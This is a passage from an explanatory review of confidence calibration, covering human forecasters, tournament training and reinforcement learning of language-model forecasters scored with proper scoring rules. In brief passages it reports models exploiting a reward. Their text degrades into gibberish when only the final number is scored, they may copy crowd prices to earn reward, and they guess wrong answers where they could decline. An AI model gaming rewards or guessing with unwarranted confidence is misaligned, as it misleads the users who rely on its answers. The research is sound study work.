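Trained confidence carries over fairly well to other ways of expressing it. Li and colleagues trained with percentages and then asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. The Llama model's AUROC on the four new datasets was 0.63, compared with 0.57 without training. They also asked it to express uncertainty in its reply, and used GPT-4o to convert phrases such as "fairly certain" into percentages. Averaged over all five datasets, the trained model's ECE was 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the untrained model under the same instruction and 0.11 for the trained model when it gave percentages.

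Asking the model for its confidence before its answer hurt the results more. On the new datasets, ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.20 and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. The model still kept about half of its gain in discrimination without an answer to judge, so it had evidently learned, in part, to recognise questions it tends to get wrong.

Ma and colleagues found that rewarding the answer and the confidence separately also improved calibration in Qwen3-14B, a larger model than the trained models discussed above, while keeping accuracy competitive. They trained and tested it only on mathematics, so the result doesn't test whether calibration carries over to a new subject. All the transfer tests discussed above used English questions with short answers that a program or another model could mark. An agent working through a long task has to judge whether a whole series of actions will succeed, and confidence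 in a single short answer may be a poor guide to that.

The model's habits before reinforcement learning also affect how well the training works. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (September 2026) reports that even models trained for calibration tend to state the same few numbers for right and wrong answers. It therefore replaces the written percentage with the relative probability of two reserved symbols, which training can adjust directly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) keeps the written number but adds supervised calibration training at the start. It compared five methods, including the combined reward and Rewarding Doubt, on familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The added training improved calibration and discrimination for all five and also raised accuracy, unlike the MIT warm-up, whose examples contained analyses of doubt but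 no confidence numbers.

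## Evidence from real forecasts and released models

Weather forecasters state probabilities every working day and soon see what happens, so they get far more practice than participants in any laboratory experiment have had. The United States Weather Bureau collected forecasts of rain and snow from across the country between April 1967 and March 1968. The stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 0.03 for the nearest of three forecast periods and 0.05 for the most distant. Lichtenstein and colleagues reprint a quarter of these data, with each calibration curve based on more than 16,800 forecasts.

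Forecasters had done worse in other studies. In 1951, eight professionals in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain that were too high over most of the scale. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found the same in 7,188 forecasts from Great Falls, Montana, and Seattle. The reviewers suspected hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. Such complaints work like an improper scoring rule, because they give forecasters a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

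Expert bridge players are also well calibrated. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1987 study by the psychologist Gideon Keren in which experts judged their chances of making a contract, which means winning as many tricks as they had promised. The paper also cites research on racetrack bettors and points out that all these people got clear, repeated feedback.

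Feedback is a plausible cause, but these bridge players and forecasters also differ from quiz-takers in other ways. Bridge players who keep misjudging contracts lose, and may quit before becoming experts. Forecasters also learn about the weather over years of practice, and some see a computer's prediction before stating their own. Murphy credited the Weather Bureau's results to growing experience with probabilities, but noted that the data came from ordinary work, while some other studies used experiments or unfamiliar kinds of event.

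The events that weather forecasters predict are also much alike. A forecaster in a town where it rains on 20% of days can be perfectly calibrated by always saying 20%, but a person answering a trivia quiz has no such base rate to use. Separating the effect of feedback from these other factors would require a group of forecasters who never learned whether it had rained, which nobody can arrange.

Experiments can vary how similar the questions are. Niu and Harvey review several in which people learned the outcome after each judgment. In one, people repeatedly judged which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden. Their overconfidence disappeared only when they received feedback. In another, on the sizes of European countries and capitals, feedback reduced underconfidence on easy questions but did not affect overconfidence on hard ones. Feedback generally had no effect when the questions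 were unrelated. Part of the weather forecasters' advantage may therefore come from facing the same kind of question every day.

Feedback can also improve confidence without improving the forecasts. In Niu and Harvey's experiments, the feedback that reduced people's overconfidence also reduced their tendency to overestimate inflation. But their overall error did not clearly fall, because feedback after every forecast made the forecasts more erratic.

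### A tournament with random assignment

Random assignment can separate the effect of training from the effect of selection. Mellers and colleagues used it on a large scale in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers put probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before a given date. Mellers and colleagues' team, the Good Judgment Project, was one of five competing university teams. They randomly assigned some of their forecasters to an online lesson of about 45 minutes and others to no lesson.

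One version of the lesson, on probability, taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Another, on scenarios, taught them to imagine more possible futures and keep their probabilities consistent. Everyone aimed to minimize their Brier score and could see it, but their pay did not depend on it. The project used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2.

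*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compares trained and untrained forecasters over all four years. The last column of the table gives the difference between the two groups, in standard deviations, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions each person chose.

| Year | Training | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained | Improvement | Size of the difference |
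|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | Probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 2011–12 | Scenario | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% | 0.5 |
| 2012–13 | Combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 0.6 |
| 2013–14 | Expanded | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 2014–15 | Expanded | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 0.3 |

These are respectable gains for less than an hour of teaching, and they lasted through tournaments of eight to ten months. The comparison may overstate the gains, however, because it leaves out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer. In the first year that left 152 untrained people but only 119 and 113 in the trained groups, and those who persevered after training may have been unusually keen. But Mellers and colleagues found a clear benefit in the first two years in a much larger sample, so keenness cannot explain all of the gains.

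The other problem is that forecasters could choose their questions. Choosing easy ones can improve a Brier score, and the adjustment for difficulty removes that advantage, but not the advantage of choosing questions on subjects they know well. The third year's lesson recommended choosing questions on familiar subjects, so some of the 6% may reflect better choices of question. The fourth year's version instead advised people to decide how much effort each question deserved.

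### Calibration, discrimination and the part played by feedback

Laboratory feedback had mostly changed calibration and left discrimination alone. Mellers and colleagues tested the two separately, and training improved both, but the evidence was much stronger for discrimination. Their test statistics imply that training accounted for about 0.4% of the variation between forecasters in calibration in each of the first two years, and for about 2% of the variation in discrimination. (They give the second year's calibration result as p < 0.05, though the printed statistic works out at about 0.052.)

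The content of the lesson probably explains the difference. The advice to look up how often similar governments have fallen gives people a way to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which a calibration graph does not. In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which principles they had used in explaining a forecast, and those who mentioned comparable past events had the best scores. But they chose when to use the principle, so the questions that suited it may also have been easier.

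All the groups were still somewhat overconfident, most of all when they forecast 100%. Those forecasts were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth. Many people had evidently forecast 100% early and never updated.

Chang and colleagues also cite *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Don Moore and others on the project, as evidence that training reduced overconfidence. But both the trained and untrained groups received Brier scores, so the experiment measures the effect of adding training to feedback, not the effect of feedback itself.

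Receiving scores for a year, without training, apparently gave forecasters no advantage. In the second year, untrained forecasters who had returned from the first averaged 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year, the untrained veterans did slightly worse than the newcomers, at 0.36 against 0.33. But the veterans had chosen to return, and the third-year newcomers included people from rival teams, so the groups may have differed from the start.

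Practice from revising forecasts on the same question is harder to rule out as a reason trained forecasters did better. In the first year, they made 1.58 forecasts per question, compared with 1.35 for untrained forecasters, and people who revised more often were more accurate. Chang and colleagues estimate that the extra revision accounted for a small part of the benefit of training, about a sixth in the first year. Nobody assigned people to revise more, so the estimate assumes that revising improved the forecasts and was not just a habit of better forecasters.

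Selection had a larger effect than any lesson. At the end of the first year, the project put its 60 best performers into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. On questions that stayed open for at least a month in the second year, the average Brier scores for forecasts in the middle two weeks were:

| Group | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.39 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.36 |
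| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.28 |
| Superforecasters | 0.19 |

The superforecasters also made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams. Their results did not slip back towards the average after the first year, as would be expected if they had been lucky. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) concludes that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created. As with the bridge experts, their excellent calibration does not by itself show that training caused it.

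### Training a model on questions with known outcomes

A language model can train on ten thousand forecasting questions in a single run, without waiting months for each result, because the questions can be about events that have already happened. Keeping the outcomes hidden from the model is difficult. The questions must concern events later than anything in its existing training data, and any news articles it is given must date from before the forecast.

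In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. They later added 100,000 automatically generated questions. They gave the model recent headlines with each question and used the negative Brier score of its probability estimate as the reward. They trained on each question only once, in date order, because a second pass would have taught the model the outcomes.

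This reward scores only calibration, but it doesn't need a bonus for correct answers because the question specifies the event, so the model cannot deliberately choose a wrong answer.

The test used 1,265 later questions. "Market" in the table means the Polymarket price at the moment of the forecast, read as a probability. The Brier scores use the modern scale from 0 to 1.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
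|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with GRPO, without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Market | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is a reinforcement learning algorithm that subtracts a baseline from each reward and does not divide by the standard deviation. Training made a small model better calibrated than o1, a much larger model that was among the strongest when the study began. The small model's Brier score was also slightly better than o1's. The market still beat every model by a wide margin.

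Part of the market's advantage over the model trained with GRPO must come from discrimination, and probably most of it does. The model's ECE was within 0.011 of the market's, but its Brier score was 0.041 worse. ECE was calculated over ten equal groups of forecasts. Even if all the model's calibration error had fallen in one group, that group would have been off by 0.54, and miscalibration would have added about 0.1 × 0.54², or 0.029, to the Brier score. If the error had been spread evenly, it would have added only 0.003. The model and the bettors forecast the same events, so the rest of the gap comes from the bettors knowing better which ones would happen. They could follow news that a list of headlines leaves out.

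A forecaster with a worse score than the market can still find some of the market's mistakes. In a simulation with one share per question, the trained model's bets made $52, compared with $39 for o1. The simulation charged one cent per trade and assumed that the bets would not move prices.

The training could also produce extreme forecasts or unreadable text. With GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, 39% of the model's forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 8%, but some replies switched between English and Chinese or became gibberish. A reward that depends only on the final number does little to keep the text before it readable. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish and for missing explanations, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

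### Five proper rules, five different forecasters

Under any strictly proper rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but a model in training may not learn to do this. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of rule matters in practice. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B five times on the same 7,076 news questions, changing only the rule, and tested it on 965 others. They left out the division that causes overconfidence.

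Two of the rules come from a family that can concentrate its penalties on a chosen part of the probability scale, in one case low probabilities and in the other those near 0.5. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²), where q is the forecast probability. It penalizes extreme errors less than the Brier score does.

| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
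|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Emphasis on low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Emphasis near 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Only 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster who said 0.285 every time would have scored 0.204. The untrained model beat that score by 0.018, and the best trained models beat it by 0.039. ECE fell by about half or more under four of the scoring rules, while AUROC rose by at most 0.026.

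The rule with its emphasis near 0.5 is strictly proper, but it barely improved calibration. Its weight at 0.1 is less than a thousandth of its weight at 0.5, so a model that gives 0.2 when it should give 0.1 loses almost nothing. Because most of the events were unlikely, many forecasts fell in the range where good and bad probabilities score almost the same under this rule.

Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to split each improvement into less bias (the tendency to forecast too high or too low overall), more information (variation that tracks events) and less noise (variation unrelated to events). For the model trained on the Brier score, less bias accounted for about 58% of the estimated improvement, more information for 37% and less noise for 4%. With the log score, the shares were 61%, 13% and 26%. The trained models also stated low probabilities much more often. More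 than half of the estimated improvement came from a general shift in the forecasts, which someone with a record of the earlier ones could have made without training a model.

The differences between the log and Brier rewards are less certain. When the investigators repeated each training run with three random starting points, both rewards had an average AUROC of 0.740, so the Brier reward no longer led in discrimination. The log reward still had the lower average ECE, at 0.043 against 0.066. The statistical model's estimate of information was still higher for the Brier reward, but this difference doesn't appear in AUROC and depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

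Combining forecasts also helps, even without training. Taking the median of five forecasts from the untrained model lowered the score from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the gain that training produced. The best result in the 2025 experiment combined seven forecasts, so some of the benefit there may have come from combining them.

The Brier score fell by 11% here and by 12% in the 2025 experiment, close to the reduction in the Good Judgment Project's best year. But the project compared trained people with untrained people who also saw their scores, while these experiments compare a model with an earlier version of the same model. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends a stricter comparison between a model trained on a proper score and one whose numbers are corrected afterwards, using the same data and computing power for both.

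### Models that look for their own evidence

Unlike members of the Good Judgment Project, who had to find their own news, the models in these experiments were given it. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to both find news and forecast from it. At each of several dates before an event, the model searches a news archive that stops at that date, reads the results, and gives a probability to every possible outcome. The model's reward for each forecast is based on a Brier score.

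They divide the expected loss into two parts. Suppose an agent finds some articles that justify a probability of 0.6. In half of such cases the full archive would justify 0.8, and in the other half 0.4. If the agent states 0.7, its expected Brier score is worse than that of someone who had read everything by

½(0.8 − 0.7)² + ½(0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.05

Of this, 0.04 is the information gap, the loss from missing articles that would have moved the probability from 0.6 to 0.8 or 0.4. The other 0.01 is the reporting gap, (0.7 − 0.6)², the loss from misjudging the articles it found. Calibration training on fixed questions can close only the reporting gap, but rewarding forecasts made after a search can reduce both.

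The model was GLM-4.5-Air, which is open and has 106 billion weights. It trained on 1,028 events, with forecasts at 3,965 event-date pairs. The tests covered events from March to May 2026 in two collections, Forecast-Dojo and FutureX. Accuracy is mainly the share of questions on which the forecast's most probable outcome occurred. These Brier scores run from 0 to 2 because many questions have more than two outcomes.

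| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

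The untrained model picked the right outcome on Forecast-Dojo nearly twice as often as random guessing would, but its probabilities reflected little of that accuracy, and its Brier score was barely better than giving every outcome the same probability. After training, its accuracy rose by nearly nine percentage points, and its Brier score matched that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026.

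Ye and colleagues tested whether training had improved the model's searching or its probabilities. They gave the articles found by the untrained model and by the trained one to the same four language models, which could not search further. These readers were the untrained and trained models themselves, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A reader's Brier score was 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained model's articles than with the untrained model's. When both models read identical articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. Most of the benefit therefore came from better probabilities, not better searching. More than half of the 0.06 advantage remained when neither model saw any articles, so part of it probably came from a change in the model's default probabilities.

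OpenForecaster, an earlier training method, transferred poorly in the experiment. It trains a model on articles that have already been retrieved. When Ye and colleagues let a model trained this way search for itself, it made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its Brier score on Forecast-Dojo was 0.765, worse than before training, although its score on FutureX improved to 0.583.

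Every model in the comparison still trailed the crowd on Forecast-Dojo. The untrained GLM model gave the actual outcome about half the probability the crowd did, using a geometric mean. Training raised this ratio to about two-thirds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached about 70%. The comparison did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so it provides little evidence about how they would perform against people.

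It was also a replay of past events. ForecastBench and the original form of FutureX instead test models on events that have not happened yet, so the outcome cannot leak through, for example, an article with the wrong date. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on a daily stream of unresolved questions, with a reward based on the Brier score once the answers are known.

A model that can see the crowd's forecast may also learn to copy it, which would earn a good score but teach the model little about events. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) therefore hides market prices during training and keeps only questions with prices between 0.10 and 0.90. The model must earn its reward through research and general knowledge.

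### How often released models guess

Most people use general-purpose models that nobody has retrained for forecasting, and the widely published figures on those models don't measure calibration. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm reports the share it answered wrongly rather than declined. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, but "guessing rate" describes it better.

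The rate differs widely between leading models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, which Artificial Analysis published in late October, reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

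A model can change its guessing rate without changing its confidence, so these figures don't rank models by calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is given 100 questions. It assigns 90% confidence to its answers on half of them and 30% on the other half. The first two rows show this model under two policies for when to answer, and the third shows a different model that can answer far fewer of the questions correctly.

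| Hypothetical model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| The same model, answers only when 90% sure | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% | 10% |
| Knows little, answers rarely | 10 | 5 | 85 | 6% | 33% |

The first two rows describe the same model with the same beliefs, yet its guessing rate falls from 100% to 9%. The third model has the lowest rate, but a third of the answers it gives are wrong. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

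The guessing rate mainly reflects a model's threshold for answering rather than declining, and how well it sorts answers above and below that threshold. A penalty for wrong answers would move the threshold. Calibration concerns the numerical confidence a model states, which this test doesn't collect. A model that guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer could still be well calibrated if it gave those guesses low confidence, but a user who saw only the answers wouldn't benefit from that.

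The rate is still useful for showing what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. It needs to be read alongside the share of all questions the model answers correctly, which shows whether a low rate comes from good judgment or from answering very few questions.

### What companies disclose about their training

Rewards for declining, supervised examples of "I don't know" and an instruction in the prompt could each lower a model's guessing rate, with or without a proper scoring rule. A low rate is therefore not enough to identify which method a company used.

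Lightning Rod Labs, where Turtel works, has published the reward formulas, learning rates and penalties for both of its studies, but its question-generating tool is proprietary. *Future-as-Label* (2026), which supplied the procedure for the five-rule comparison, uses the log score as the reward, and a separate program with access to later news determines what happened.

TypeSafe, another company, has disclosed less about Jev, a model it offers as an online service. Jev reads a document or record and, rather than writing text, returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, such as the departments that could handle a complaint. TypeSafe calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions", which suggests a reward like those in the published experiments. But according to Antunes and colleagues, TypeSafe has not published the method or the model's architecture. Outsiders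 therefore cannot tell whether the reward is proper, or whether the training avoids the division that produces overconfidence.

Antunes and colleagues, who are developing a rival design at the software company Softplan, cite the first independent comparison of models like Jev. Customers can describe what "yes" and "no" mean for a given question. When the testers swapped the two descriptions, about half of Jev's answers changed, so good calibration under one wording doesn't guarantee good calibration under another. In the same comparison, classifiers trained separately for each task were the most accurate on almost every labelled benchmark.
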